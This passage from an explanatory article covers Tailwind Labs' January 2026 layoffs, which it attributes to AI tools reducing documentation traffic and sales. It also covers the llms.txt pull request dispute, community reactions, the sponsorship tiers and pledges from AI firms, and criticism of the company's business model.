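# Industry and community responses to the January 2026 Tailwind Labs layoffs

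## What Tailwind Labs sold and what it disclosed in January 2026

Tailwind CSS is a free, open-source framework that web developers use to style pages. The Canadian programmer Adam Wathan released it in 2017, and Tailwind Labs, a small company that he runs, maintains it. The company paid its staff mainly by selling ready-made page designs to people who already used the framework. On 6 January 2026 it laid off three of its four engineers, and the next day Wathan blamed the "brutal impact" of AI on the business. His disclosure drew sponsors and critics, and prompted proposals that AI firms pay for the open-source software their products rely on. In September 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify took the Tailwind team in-house (Nichols, 2026, *Tailwind finds "stable, long-term home" with Shopify acquisition*).

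### The free framework

HTML holds a web page's text and structure, while CSS sets its colours, spacing and layout. With plain CSS, a developer usually writes the styling rules in a separate file, gives each rule a name such as "card", and attaches that name to a part of the page. Tailwind CSS instead supplies many very small rules, called utility classes, which developers write directly into the HTML. The class `font-bold` makes text bold, `text-center` centres it, and `p-4` adds a set amount of space inside a box. One button may use a dozen of these classes.

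Few people can remember all the class names, so developers kept looking them up on Tailwind Labs' documentation site, which later became the company's main sales channel.

By January 2026 Tailwind CSS had more than 92,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Neowin's *Tailwind lays off 75% employees as AI kills majority of its revenue*. *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (Gooding, 2026) lists Cloudflare, Shopify and OpenAI among the companies that build on it. The AI tools Lovable, Bolt and v0, which build whole websites from a written request, also routinely use it to style pages, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*.

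None of these users has to pay Tailwind Labs, because the company publishes the framework under the MIT licence, a common open-source licence. Anyone may copy, change and redistribute the code, including inside a product they sell, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The same terms apply to a student and to an AI company whose app builder puts Tailwind CSS into every site it generates. Tailwind Labs cannot withdraw those terms from code it has already released, so it had to pay salaries with income from something other than the framework.

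### The paid product

Most of Tailwind Labs' money came from Tailwind UI, a collection of components and templates that went on sale in 2020. About five months after the release, Wathan put the product's revenue at almost $2 million in *Tailwind CSS: From Side-Project Byproduct to Multi-Million Dollar Business*. The company renamed it Tailwind Plus in 2025, and Wathan assured customers in *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus* that it would remain a one-time purchase.

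Buyers got more than 500 component examples, such as sign-up forms, tables and shopping carts, along with complete website templates and Catalyst, a kit of interface parts for the programming library React. Developers could paste all of this code into their projects and alter it. On the Tailwind CSS sales page, a personal licence cost $299 and a team licence for up to 25 people cost $979. Both gave lifetime access, including to anything the company added later. The Tailwind Plus licence was much stricter than the MIT licence. Buyers could build any number of websites with the components, but could not repackage them as a competing set of templates.

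In March 2026, Wathan explained to Rob Walling, who hosts the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us, why Tailwind Labs charged a single payment. A subscriber, he said, could have joined for a month, downloaded everything and cancelled. He also believed that more people bought because there was no subscription to put them off. He did not expect Tailwind CSS to stay popular indefinitely, so he wanted to save as much profit as possible while it did.

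That choice meant Tailwind Plus constantly needed new customers, because people who had already bought a licence paid nothing more. In 2024, according to PPC Land, Tailwind Labs advertised engineering posts at $250,000 to $300,000 in total compensation. Funding one such post would take roughly 840 to 1,000 new personal licence sales every year at $299 each. The company also earned money from sponsorship and educational products.

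Tailwind Labs found customers through its documentation. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* describes how developers searched Google for how to do something, landed on the documentation, saw the commercial products there, and sometimes bought one. Wathan called the documentation the company's entire distribution. As long as more use of the framework meant more visits to the documentation, the free product advertised the paid ones at almost no cost.

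### Fewer visitors, and fewer buyers among them

Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, a 2026 podcast interview, contains Wathan's fullest account of what went wrong. The interviewer, Matt Stauffer, runs Tighten, a software consultancy, and once worked with Wathan. Wathan described two separate losses, the second adding to the first.

First, visits to the documentation fell even as installations of Tailwind CSS kept climbing. Developers who once searched for the right utility class can now ask an AI coding assistant in their code editor, and often the assistant writes the classes itself. People who never opened the documentation didn't learn that Tailwind Plus existed.

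The second loss was in demand for Tailwind Plus, which saved developers the work of designing things like pricing tables and sign-up forms. An AI assistant does the same job on request, usually in Tailwind CSS, and at no extra cost to someone who already pays for the assistant. So even developers who reached the documentation and noticed the product had less reason to spend $299 on it.

In a GitHub comment on 7 January, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Wathan wrote that traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was "down close to 80%". On his podcast the same day, he said Tailwind was about three times as popular as when traffic peaked. If that is right, a given amount of use produced about a fifth as many visits as it did at the peak.

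Wathan gave no starting date for the revenue figure in his comment, but he told Walling that revenue had peaked at the beginning of 2023, so the two falls probably cover the same three years. In that conversation, Walling recalled a drop of "maybe 70%" from the peak, and Wathan did not correct him. The higher figure is better supported because Wathan wrote it himself in the week of the layoffs, but both are round numbers from a private company.

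Revenue from a product like this is the number of visits, times the share of visits that end in a purchase, times the price. If the price held steady, a 40% fall in visits would by itself have cut revenue by 40%, but revenue fell by 80%. Each remaining visit must therefore have brought in only about a third of what it did in early 2023, or half if Walling's figure is correct. By this reckoning, revenue would still have been far below its peak even if the company had recovered all its lost traffic.

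The calculation is crude because it treats all revenue as though it came through the documentation, and it cannot show why visitors stopped buying. Wathan called AI a big part of the story, but he gave Walling two other explanations. The first was that developers were still discovering Tailwind and switching to it at the start of 2023, whereas practically all of them had heard of it by 2026. The second was that free alternatives to the paid components had multiplied in the meantime.

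### The forecast and the decision to cut

Wathan knew well before January that sales were slipping. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Code and the Coding Coders who Code it, he said that revenue had started to shrink and that the year-long effort to produce version 4 of the framework had left little time for the commercial side. But he did not realize that revenue was still falling. Each month's revenue was only slightly lower than the last and the company could still pay everyone, so he kept assuming that the decline had stopped.

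Over the Christmas break he plotted the trend. He told Walling that each month brought in about $15,000 less revenue than the one before, and that the company would be unable to make payroll within six or seven months. He told Stauffer that expenses would exceed revenue in about six months.

Tailwind Labs had no venture capital to draw on, and Wathan would not consider loans. He said openly that the founders had taken substantial profits out of the company in good years, but he thought it made no sense for them to subsidise a company that could not support itself.

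The two figures also imply that Tailwind Labs was not yet losing money. If revenue was falling by $15,000 a month and would drop to the level of expenses in six or seven months, it still exceeded them by about $90,000 to $105,000 a month at the time of the forecast. Wathan acted on the decline in revenue while the company's bank balance was still sound.

He told Walling that he could have kept the whole team and kept trying to restore growth, which was what everyone wanted, but he had already tried for two years without success and could not control whether the next attempt would work. If it failed, he would eventually have had to tell the staff that their jobs were gone and that there was too little money left for proper severance. He said he could not have lived with that. By cutting in January, he could give the three engineers what he called "a really healthy severance" and help them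 look for work without the added pressure of a financial emergency.

The layoffs gave the company more time, though perhaps not much. If the three engineers earned what the company had advertised in 2024, their departure saved between $62,000 and $75,000 a month, before severance. At the existing rate of decline, four or five months would have used up that saving, and the company would have faced the same problem again towards the end of 2026. Wathan told Stauffer that the cuts would put the business in a good place as long as some of its new work began to turn revenue around.

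That work was already under way. In the last weeks of 2025, Wathan devoted one episode of his podcast, *Adam's Morning Walk*, to what the company should build with AI and another to a design tool it was considering.

### What "75%" meant

The most widely repeated figure was that Tailwind Labs had laid off 75% of its engineers, or three of four. Wathan said he deliberately used a percentage because "3 people" understated the effect on a company where one engineer now had to do the work of four.

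Neowin's headline applied the 75% figure to all employees, which is about double the real proportion. The company had eight people at its largest. According to The Decoder, three owners, one engineer and one part-time employee remained, so the cut removed three people out of eight, or a little under 40%. PPC Land counted only the three co-founders and the engineer among those remaining. Wathan later told Stauffer that the company was "five people or something like that", which fits The Decoder's count.

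### The comment and the podcast of 7 January

Wathan disclosed the layoffs on 7 January in a GitHub comment, writing that 75% of the engineering team had lost their jobs "yesterday". Tailwind Labs made no formal announcement. He was replying to a complaint about the delay on pull request 2388, a proposed code change that a developer had submitted about seven weeks earlier. The developer had offered to add an llms.txt file, a plain-text version of the documentation for AI tools to read, to the documentation site. Wathan had left the request alone because he expected the file to reduce visits to the site further.

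That wording implies that the layoffs happened on 6 January. Wathan gave Stauffer the same order of events, but he told Walling he remembered the complaint arriving on the same day as the layoffs. The comment he wrote at the time is probably more reliable.

Most of the comment concerned money. He wrote that any time he spent on free features was time taken from making sure the remaining staff kept getting paid. He now saw "just no correlation" between making Tailwind easier to use and being able to fund its development. He warned that unless he could fix that, nobody would be paid to work on the framework and it would become "unmaintained abandonware".

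On the same day he released a 33-minute podcast episode titled "We had six months left". He told Walling that he had no strategic aim and was only venting to what had until then been a small audience. Much of the episode was about the forecast and the traffic figures. He also said, as Gooding quotes him, that he felt like an idiot for building something so widely used without finding a way for it to support eight people. He spent the last few minutes on the three engineers he had laid off, describing what each was good at and offering to be a reference for them.

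## The first reactions from developers and users

Wathan disclosed the layoffs under pull request 2388, which a developer with the username quantizor had opened on 18 November 2025. According to the description that the developer Walker copied to his blog, the code would extract the text of every documentation page, combine it and serve it at /llms.txt. An AI coding assistant could then load all the documentation at once instead of working through pages laid out for human readers.

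The name comes from a convention that Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed in 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) describes Howard's file as a short guide to a website, with a title, a summary and links to the important pages. quantizor's version was much bigger because it contained the pages themselves. Neither version controls access, so AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can read a public site whether or not it has the file.

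### The exchange on GitHub

While the proposal waited, quantizor asked Tailwind Labs employees to review it, and other developers asked why nobody had accepted it. On 7 January Wathan closed it with a short reply, which Sebin reproduced in the blog post *Tailwind*. This first reply did not mention the layoffs. Wathan wrote that he had more important things to do, such as working out how to make enough money to sustain the business. He also said he was worried about losing visits to the documentation, and added that the company "may add this one day".

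quantizor took the refusal badly. He told Wathan that technology changes all the time and that this "isn't an excuse to be a dick", and warned him not to expect any more free work. Those words come from a Hacker News user, katdork, who quoted them as examples of unprofessional behaviour and had already complained about quantizor's conduct in the pull request.

Wathan's longer comment, which revealed the layoffs, answered two other critics by name. Weichart (2026) reproduced it in full. PaulRBerg had pointed out that Tailwind Labs already gave its paying sponsors an AGENTS.md file, which holds instructions for AI coding assistants, and had suggested that Wathan was hiding his real motives. Wathan replied that he resented the accusation and that the sponsors' file was a short list of his own opinions on how to write Tailwind well, with none of the documentation.

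The second critic, mtsears4, was friendlier and argued that the llms.txt file would help people build more with Tailwind, and faster. Wathan said he agreed "in spirit" and could "totally see the value in the feature". He wanted to offer documentation suited to AI tools eventually, but was nervous about doing so before he found a way to protect the company's income.

The thread grew to hundreds of comments. Wathan thanked people for their support on GitHub, Twitter and Hacker News, and wrote "We'll figure it out I'm sure." He then locked the thread, according to Neowin, and it was already locked when Gooding wrote about it on 8 January.

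### Hacker News, X and other projects

Most of the traceable argument took place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A post there by kevlened, *Creators of Tailwind laid off 75% of their engineering team*, had 1,397 points and 802 comments about a day after it went up. The discussion was large for the site but a poor guide to what Tailwind's users thought. Several people commented many times, at least one of the critics had never used Tailwind, and long stretches of the thread were about universal basic income, open-source licences or the future of web search.

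Microsoft engineer Marcos Rivas asked readers on X to imagine how other CSS frameworks must be doing if the most popular one was in such trouble. The developer who blogs as devspresso had a similar worry about new frameworks, which start without Tailwind's fame.

On the forum of Django, a free web framework that depends partly on sponsors, *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??* raised the fear that a fall in documentation traffic like Tailwind's would make the project less attractive to companies, which sponsor it partly for visibility. The poster had no visitor statistics for Django's site and was extrapolating from Tailwind's.

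### The argument over llms.txt

One GitHub commenter, quoted in kevlened's *GitHub Pull Request Proposes LLM-Optimized Documentation Endpoint for Tailwind CSS*, argued for accepting the file on commercial grounds. The commenter said that anyone who wants to make money from software should make it as easy to use as possible, because every satisfied user is a potential customer. This ordinary business advice had worked for Tailwind Labs for years, but it assumes that users find out there is something to buy. Wathan answered that wider use no longer brought in money.

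Another argument concerned accuracy, since an assistant that relies on its training data may write code for an old version of a product. In November 2025, a PostgreSQL user asked for an llms.txt file for this reason in an exchange with Gustafsson (2025), *Add a llms.txt file to the docs for AIs to learn*. The user listed Next.js, Stripe, Better Auth and Zod as projects that already had one. The concern also applied to Tailwind CSS, because version 4, released in 2025, renamed some classes and changed how developers configure the framework. An assistant trained mostly on version 3 could easily make mistakes.

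Critics also doubted that withholding the file would bring anybody back to the documentation. The Hacker News user esperent described using AI agents to build a site with Tailwind, without an llms.txt file and without once looking at the classes or visiting Tailwind's website. He knew CSS well and had expected to fix things by hand, but had not needed to.

ibejoeb, another Hacker News user, saw a bad incentive in the business itself. If the company earned money only when people read the documentation, it would gain from a framework that was harder to use without it. Nobody in the discussion showed that Wathan had made Tailwind CSS harder to use for this reason, and his complaint was that he had made it easier and earned nothing from the improvement. Still, the pull request was a case in which he turned down something he thought useful because of its likely effect on sales.

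Several people thought he was entitled to refuse. The software engineer Hugo Lassiege, whom Gooding quotes, called the refusal "simply an economic reality" and said it was not anti-AI. SpicyLemonZest wrote on Hacker News that he would not accept a contribution named "cannibalize_my_revenue.txt" either. He also said that the documentation site, unlike the framework, does not have a free licence. If that is right, other developers would need permission to take the documentation and publish their own version of the file.

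As a possible compromise, commenters suggested charging for AI access, through either a fee for each automated request or a paid server that would feed Tailwind's documentation and components directly to coding assistants. This would have given Wathan a source of income that did not depend on people seeing a web page, which he said he was missing. But assistants can already read the public documentation for free, so a paid service would have needed to offer something more. Some people also disliked the idea, and the Hacker News user jandy pointed to the downvotes on GitHub comments that proposed a paywall.

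Nuxt, another web framework, had taken the opposite course after the hosting company Vercel acquired it, making its paid component collection free and publishing llms.txt files, as Gooding reports. This shows that a project can welcome AI tools when it no longer depends on selling components. Tailwind Labs could not easily follow this example in January because it still had to cover its payroll from sales.

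### Does such a file change traffic?

Wathan predicted that fewer people would visit the documentation if it had an llms.txt file. An obvious test would be to compare visits to a documentation site before and after it published one. The large studies of llms.txt measured other things, though they narrow the question.

*We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) used data from 137,210 domains that run analytics software from Ahrefs, the search-marketing company where Linehan works. About 38,000 of them published an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. The remaining 1,100 or so received about 22,000 requests, a fifth of which came from identifiable AI tools. SE Ranking's *Does LLMs.txt impact your AI visibility and citations?*, a separate study of nearly 300,000 domains, found no relation between having the file and how often AI systems cited a domain. These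 results suggest that publishing the file has very little effect for an ordinary website.

A site like Tailwind's might be an exception, because its readers are programmers. In Linehan's data, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, fetched llms.txt files more often than any AI search or assistant bot. John Mueller of Google described the file as a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that read developer documentation. AI bots in the data never requested llms.txt files that did not exist, which suggests that agents fetch the file only when a link or a user directs them to it. Coding agents would therefore probably have used Tailwind's file if the documentation had linked to it. Request counts for the file cannot show whether agents would have replaced human visits to the ordinary pages.

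Tailwind's own history is better evidence, because its documentation lost about 40% of its traffic without an llms.txt file. The Hacker News commenter baxtr suggested a second cause besides coding assistants: Google now answers many questions on its results page. Refusing to add the file would not reverse either cause. It could protect only the visits of people who still open the documentation when their assistant makes a mistake or lacks some detail, and who would stop if the assistant improved.

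That was probably a small share of the remaining traffic, though nobody has measured it. The refusal probably did little harm to users either, because assistants could already read the documentation page by page, and a developer who wanted the text in one place could prepare a copy for private use. Wathan was right that easier AI access would not help his sales, but withholding the file would not restore them either, as his critics said.

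His commercial reason for refusing was that Tailwind Labs needed documentation visits to sell Tailwind Plus. That reason largely disappeared in September 2026, when the team joined Shopify and Tailwind Labs (2026) announced that it would close sign-ups for new customers and stop trying to grow the business around the framework.

### Hostility and support

Some of the anger was more about the conduct of the proposal's author than about money. On Hacker News, bilekas was appalled that he posted his responses as TikTok videos. katdork noticed that the pull request used markdown-to-jsx, a library that quantizor maintains, and claimed that the proposal was an excuse to get the library into Tailwind's website. Another user remarked that persuading a project to adopt one's own library would be a good first step in a supply-chain attack, in which someone later slips harmful code into an update. Both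 were guessing about motives, and developers often want to reuse their own libraries, usually for innocent reasons.

Wathan's defenders could be harsh too. port11 had written down the usernames of critics on GitHub to avoid ever hiring them. Others replied that this was a petty way to choose employees, and one said he had written down port11's name in return. waffletower, who had criticised the company in the GitHub thread without having used Tailwind, thought the business model needed rethinking and complained that people there were downvoting reasonable posts. He also wondered how big the marketing team was, and another user told him there wasn't one.

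The Hacker News user refulgentis found the tone of the comments too flattering. He searched them for "Adam" and reported that every comment using the name was positive. lazyasciiart replied by citing two hostile comments that clearly addressed Wathan without naming him, including one that accused him of putting customers' money ahead of helping them. The search had mostly returned comments from people who liked Wathan enough to use his first name. Many of them were customers. freedomben, who had bought Tailwind UI years earlier, recommended it to others and told Wathan that "the voices criticizing you are not the only voices".

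Gooding reports that many people in the GitHub thread bought licences or sponsorships to show support, but gives no number. Some of Tailwind's admirers had already bought licences without much need for them. On Hacker News, dfee described an earlier purchase as "a bit of a Kickstarter investment" and said they had used the product less than planned. Another commenter, hdra, had barely used it outside a few abandoned side projects and said that supporting Wathan had probably mattered more than the components.

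This goodwill was hard to turn into steady income. Many of the people most inclined to help were existing customers, who had no reason to buy a second licence. figassis, a customer since 2022, said he would happily pay 20% of the original price for another year of updates, but Tailwind Labs did not offer that option. New customers paid only once, so with revenue falling by about $15,000 each month, the company would have needed roughly 50 extra personal licence sales in the first month, 100 in the second and 150 in the third to keep revenue level.

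Licence purchases came too late to help the three engineers, who needed work. Wathan recommended them on his podcast, calling them "three of the most talented people I've ever worked with" and saying he would be jealous of any company that hired them.

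## Sponsorship from AI companies and other firms

Most of Tailwind's loyal customers already owned a lifetime licence and had little left to buy. Companies could contribute more through the monthly sponsorships that Tailwind Labs had started selling six months before the layoffs. On 8 January 2026, the day after Wathan's disclosure, the hosting company Vercel, Google's AI Studio team, the AI app builder Lovable and several others publicly promised to sponsor Tailwind. By the next day, Tailwind's website listed 70 corporate sponsors. In March, Wathan said that the sponsors' money alone covered the company's expenses.

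### What the partner programme sold

Wathan announced the sponsorship programme, Tailwind Insiders, on 4 July 2025. For $120 a year, an individual got access to a private chat community, early documentation for unreleased features, editor themes, source code from the team's demos and the AGENTS.md file that a critic later brought up in the GitHub thread.

Companies paid much more. An earlier version of the sponsor page, Tailwind Labs' *Support the future of Tailwind CSS*, offered them three tiers.

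| Tier | Per month | Per year | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $500 | $6,000 | Logo on the sponsors page; Insiders benefits for the whole team |
| Ambassador | $2,500 | $30,000 | The above, plus a rotating logo on the homepage, a place in the website showcase, Tailwind Plus for the team and a private channel to Tailwind's staff |
| Partner | $5,000 | $60,000 | A permanent homepage logo, top position on the sponsors page, a featured showcase spot, faster bug fixes, and Insiders and Tailwind Plus for the team |

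One Partner brought in as much revenue as 500 individual members. Sponsors could cancel at any time and kept their benefits until the end of the billing period. Tailwind Labs usually turned away companies that sold competing Tailwind components, and it reserved the right to refuse businesses that might reflect badly on the project.

Much of what the higher tiers offered was advertising. On the page, Tailwind Labs promised more than 10 million website visitors a month, so a Partner paid about 50 cents per thousand visitors for its logo and everything else. The cost per person who saw the logo was higher, because a developer who arrives from a search engine may never see the homepage. Like Tailwind Plus, the advertising lost value if people stopped visiting the site. Faster bug fixes and access to the team did not depend on visitors, and they mattered most to companies with a lot of Tailwind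 code.

Tailwind Labs later replaced the price list. Its current page, *Partners*, gives no prices. Companies negotiate a deal instead, which can include a Slack channel, calls with the team or priority for a particular bug. In the page's testimonials, the founder of Resend praises the exposure to developers, and Vercel's chief of software values getting quick answers from Tailwind's staff. Tailwind Labs chose these testimonials to attract sponsors, so they show what satisfied sponsors liked but not how many were satisfied. Tailwind Labs was still using the page to recruit partners in late November 2026, two months after the team joined Shopify.

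### Who came forward

PPC Land collected six announcements that companies or their executives made on X on 8 January.

| Company | What it does | What it promised | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Hosts websites; makes the AI app builder v0 | Sponsorship, and talks about a longer-term commitment | Not disclosed |
| Lovable | Builds apps and websites with AI | Sponsorship; its founder urged other founders to do the same | Not disclosed |
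| Google AI Studio | Builds apps from a prompt with Google's Gemini models | Sponsorship, and finding ways "to do more together" | Not disclosed |
| Gumroad | Runs a platform for selling creators' work | Sponsorship as a Partner | $5,000 a month at the list price |
| Profound | Tracks how brands appear in AI answers | Sponsorship as a Partner | $5,000 a month at the list price |
| Macroscope | Makes software | To be "a small supporter" | Not disclosed |

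None of the six stated a dollar amount. Gumroad and Profound each named their tier, which implies a price. Macroscope could have been referring to the Supporter tier or simply being modest.

Google's contribution caused the most speculation. One Hacker News commenter thought it might be anywhere from $6,000 a year, the price of the cheapest tier, to a couple of million dollars. Tailwind Labs has since published short pages about many of its partners, and *Google AI Studio supports Tailwind CSS* places the AI Studio team in the Partner tier. At January's prices, that meant $60,000 a year, unless Google negotiated a different amount.

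Vercel had helped Tailwind long before it became a paying sponsor. Wathan wrote on X that Vercel had hosted all of Tailwind Labs' sites for free for years, which he said would have been expensive given their traffic. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, called the new sponsorship "a given" and described Tailwind as foundational web infrastructure. Tailwind Labs now lists Vercel and v0 as separate partners but does not say whether Vercel pays for both.

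Lovable's founder, Anton Osika, wrote that every app built on Lovable uses Tailwind and that "we owe them a lot". He did not name a sponsorship tier. PPC Land repeats an estimate by Hacker News users that Lovable took in $250 million a year. If that figure is right, even the top tier would have cost Lovable about 0.02% of its revenue.

Tailwind Labs' *Supabase supports Tailwind CSS* lists the database company Supabase as a Partner too. The page has no date, but PPC Land did not include Supabase among the earlier sponsors, so Supabase probably joined after the layoffs. The same reasoning applies to the AI coding editor Kiro, the AI code reviewer Greptile and the web development podcast Syntax, which now have partner pages.

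Sanity, a software company that already sponsored Tailwind, was unusually open about how much it gave. In *Open Source Pledge 2025* (Hillestad and Melvær, 2026), its chief executive and its head of developer community write that Sanity had committed $30,000 earlier in 2025 and doubled this to $60,000 when it learned of the layoffs. They do not name a sponsorship tier, but the two sums match the annual prices of the Ambassador and Partner tiers. The money was part of the Open Source Pledge, under which a company pays maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer it employs. Tailwind received about 41% of the $146,000 that Sanity pledged for the year, more than any other project.

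### The sponsors Tailwind already had

PPC Land describes the January sponsorships as a dramatic reversal, because companies whose AI products generate Tailwind code had until then paid its creators nothing. That was true of Lovable, but PPC Land's own list of earlier sponsors includes the AI code editor Cursor, the AI app builder Bolt and the AI code reviewer CodeRabbit, along with Shopify, Resend and others. Cursor was a sponsor before anyone knew about the layoffs.

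The list is flawed, however, because it also names Gumroad and Profound, which PPC Land counts among the companies that joined on 8 January. The most likely explanation is that PPC Land copied the names from Tailwind's website after those two had signed up.

The best-known estimate of what sponsors were paying has a similar problem. After Google's announcement, a Hacker News commenter wrote that 29 companies were already sponsoring Tailwind, 16 of them at $60,000 a year, for a total of about $1.1 million. That total is consistent with the price list. Sixteen Partners would pay $960,000, and the other 13 companies would bring the total close to $1.1 million if two or three were Ambassadors and the rest Supporters.

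The commenter's count of 16 sponsors may include new ones, because some had already signed up by the time of the comment. PPC Land's list of earlier sponsors also has 16 names, two of which were probably new. Another commenter recalled the company claiming $800,000 a year in sponsorship during 2025. Both dollar figures are second-hand, and the estimate assumes that no sponsor had a discount, so a range of $800,000 to $1.1 million is safer than either.

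Even the lower figure was a lot for an open-source project, and several people on Hacker News asked how a company with that much support could be in trouble. Salaries explain a good part of the trouble. At the pay Tailwind Labs advertised in 2024, four engineers would have cost $1 million to $1.2 million a year, roughly everything the sponsors paid.

Wathan recalled struggling to find sponsors before January. He told Tighten that some of the companies that became sponsors after the layoffs had not answered when he approached them earlier.

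### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, do not appear to have become sponsors. Neither has a known partner page on Tailwind's website, and neither was among the companies that announced sponsorships on 8 January. They may still have paid something, since a lower-tier sponsor might have no page of its own and a former sponsor's page might have been removed. When Google and Vercel announced their support, a Hacker News commenter thanked them and said that OpenAI and Anthropic should do something similar because they also benefited from Tailwind.

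According to *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, an entry in Tailwind Labs' showcase of websites, OpenAI built both its redesigned website and the ChatGPT interface with Tailwind CSS. OpenAI therefore had reason to care about the framework, both because its own pages depended on it and because its models wrote Tailwind code for other people. Anthropic's models also write Tailwind code, and Wathan uses them to add features to the framework.

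Google was the only developer of a leading AI model among the six companies PPC Land reported on. The others were mostly firms that build products on such models or sell tools to the developers Tailwind reaches, and they had the most to gain from a logo on Tailwind's homepage. A company like OpenAI, whose product hundreds of millions of people already used, had little need for such advertising. This may help explain who signed up, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given a reason for staying out.

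### How much the new money changed

On 9 January, the software executive Rob Mensching counted 34 Partners, 4 Ambassadors and 32 Supporters listed as sponsors on Tailwind's website (Mensching, 2026, *How can Tailwind CSS be so popular yet still struggle with sustainability*). At list prices they would pay $196,000 a month, or about $2.35 million a year, which is more than double the highest estimate of what sponsors had been paying before.

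The layoffs resulted from a decline in monthly revenue, which Wathan said was falling by about $15,000 each month. A sponsor that pays $60,000 a year brings in $5,000 a month, so three new sponsors offset one month's decline. If product revenue keeps falling at the same rate, the company needs three more sponsors every month to make up for it. This calculation relies on reported figures because Tailwind Labs has not published accounts.

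The number of Partners rose from 16 to 34 between the Hacker News estimate and Mensching's count. The 18 new Partners would add $90,000 a month, enough to offset six months of decline. Including new sponsors in the lower tiers, the total gain would be about $104,000 a month, enough to offset seven months. If sponsorship had been only $800,000 a year beforehand, the gain would offset more than eight months.

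On Startups for the Rest of Us, Wathan told Rob Walling that company sponsorships now brought in enough to cover expenses "without us even worrying about the products". He said that the response had changed the direction of the business financially. If that is right, the company could pay its bills without any Tailwind Plus sales for as long as the sponsors stayed. The earlier calculations, which suggest that the new money would only delay the company's financial problems, assume that it still needed product revenue.

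However, he was describing a company of about five people, after the layoffs had cut its costs. He did not say what the expenses were, or whether sponsors could also have paid for the original team of eight. The result was also partly lucky timing. The programme had been running since July, so a company that heard about the layoffs could choose a tier and pay the same day. Wathan said he was grateful to have had everything set up before the attention came.

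### Would the sponsors stay?

In his interview with Tighten, Wathan called the new sponsorship income in many ways the best kind of revenue, because sponsors expected only that the team would maintain and improve the framework. But he had always been wary of depending on "charity as a business". He said a company in difficulty can easily cut a sponsorship first, but will keep paying for a product that solves a problem it has.

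He also said that so many companies had become sponsors at the same time because the layoffs had become a news story about AI destroying jobs, and sponsoring Tailwind let a company be one of "the good guys" in it. He stressed that he was grateful for support of any size or duration. But he did not know how long the sponsors could justify paying, and he said he could not bet the business on them.

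Mensching had the same worry and pointed to the earlier case of OpenSSL, the free encryption software that much of the web relied on. After researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in OpenSSL, in 2014, the project received millions of dollars, but Mensching writes that the support dropped off after a year or two as people forgot about Heartbleed. He thought that sponsors usually pay for marketing reasons, and that sponsoring Tailwind was especially good marketing in the week of the layoffs.

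The comparison with OpenSSL is useful but imperfect, because OpenSSL had no homepage that millions of web developers visited and so had less to offer sponsors once the crisis had passed. Tailwind's sponsors continued to receive advertising and access to the team, although their homepage logos became less noticeable alongside those of more than 30 other Partners.

By March, Wathan was more positive about what sponsors were paying for. He told Walling on Startups for the Rest of Us that he had once taken "an irrational amount of pride" in funding open source from the profits of a real product and had hated the idea of living on donations, but had since changed his mind a little. He reasoned that companies do not usually give money away for nothing, so those that paid must see some value in the publicity or in being able to "skip the line" with a bug report.

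Walling argued that sponsorship was also valuable because a company with thousands of lines of Tailwind code wants somebody to keep maintaining the framework, which would be expensive to replace. He had used another free interface framework at a previous company and seen its maintainers abandon it within two years. Wathan agreed and compared sponsorship to an insurance policy. He also said that Tailwind Labs should probably have sold larger packages to companies earlier.

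Hillestad and Melvær made the same case from the sponsor's side. They wrote that Sanity's payment "isn't charity", because Sanity uses Tailwind for its marketing sites, documentation and internal tools. Sanity also made its first commitment before the layoffs turned sponsorship into good publicity.

The weakness of the insurance argument is that every user gets the protection, whether or not they pay. If Sanity's $60,000 helps maintain Tailwind CSS, companies that paid nothing benefit just as much. Each of them can reasonably hope that others will cover the cost. A sponsor in financial trouble can also stop paying and keep using the framework, though it would lose its logo placement, its priority for bug fixes and its direct line to the team. Those extras are therefore important to the programme's survival, even though they are not what the money mainly pays for.

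Mensching proposed instead that Tailwind adopt his Open Source Maintenance Fee, under which the source code keeps its free licence but companies that use the ready-built package agree to pay. A small firm would pay $10 a month. He estimated that at least 26,000 companies use Tailwind, so at that rate the fee would bring in about $260,000 a month if all of them paid.

That assumption is very optimistic. About three-quarters of those companies would have to pay before the fee matched the sponsorship he had tallied on 9 January. Mensching's own project had 170 paying companies nine months after he introduced the fee, which would bring in $1,700 a month if all of them paid the small-company price. His scheme would tie income to the number of companies using the framework, a connection Wathan said he lacked, but thousands of companies would have to pay the small fee to replace a few dozen large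 sponsors.

### The three engineers

The January sponsors arrived too late to prevent the layoffs, and they did not reverse them. Shortly after the announcements, *When the tech leopard eats your face*, a post on the blog Go Make Things, listed the support from Vercel and Google and added: "No word on all those employees that were fired, though." The post was openly hostile to Tailwind, which it blamed for lowering the pay of CSS specialists, and it expressed limited sympathy for engineers on $275,000 a year. But it was right that the companies had promised money to the project and had said nothing about the people who had lost their jobs.

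There is no sign that Tailwind Labs rehired any of the three engineers it laid off. When Wathan spoke to Tighten about the new sponsors, he said the company still had about five people, the number left after the layoffs. Tailwind Labs did not mention the engineers when it announced the move to Shopify in September.

On paper, the company could have afforded to rehire the three engineers. The new sponsorship was worth about $104,000 a month, more than their combined pay at the advertised salaries. But product sales would have kept falling. With the full team, expenses would have overtaken revenue in about 13 or 14 months, rather than six or seven without the new sponsorship, if every sponsor stayed and the decline continued at the same rate.

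That estimate excludes severance and any sponsors who joined later. Still, it suggests that rehiring would have been risky, because the company would have needed to find new income within about a year while relying on sponsors who could cancel in any month. Wathan had made the cuts to avoid that kind of risk.

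## Criticism of Tailwind's business model and the replies

The January sponsors covered Tailwind Labs' bills, but sales of Tailwind Plus were still shrinking. Several software founders and executives thought the company would have been in trouble even without AI. Some blamed the product, others the price or the company's reliance on its documentation to find customers. Wathan answered much of this criticism when he talked to Rob Walling in March, and accepted some of it.

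### Selling what AI can write

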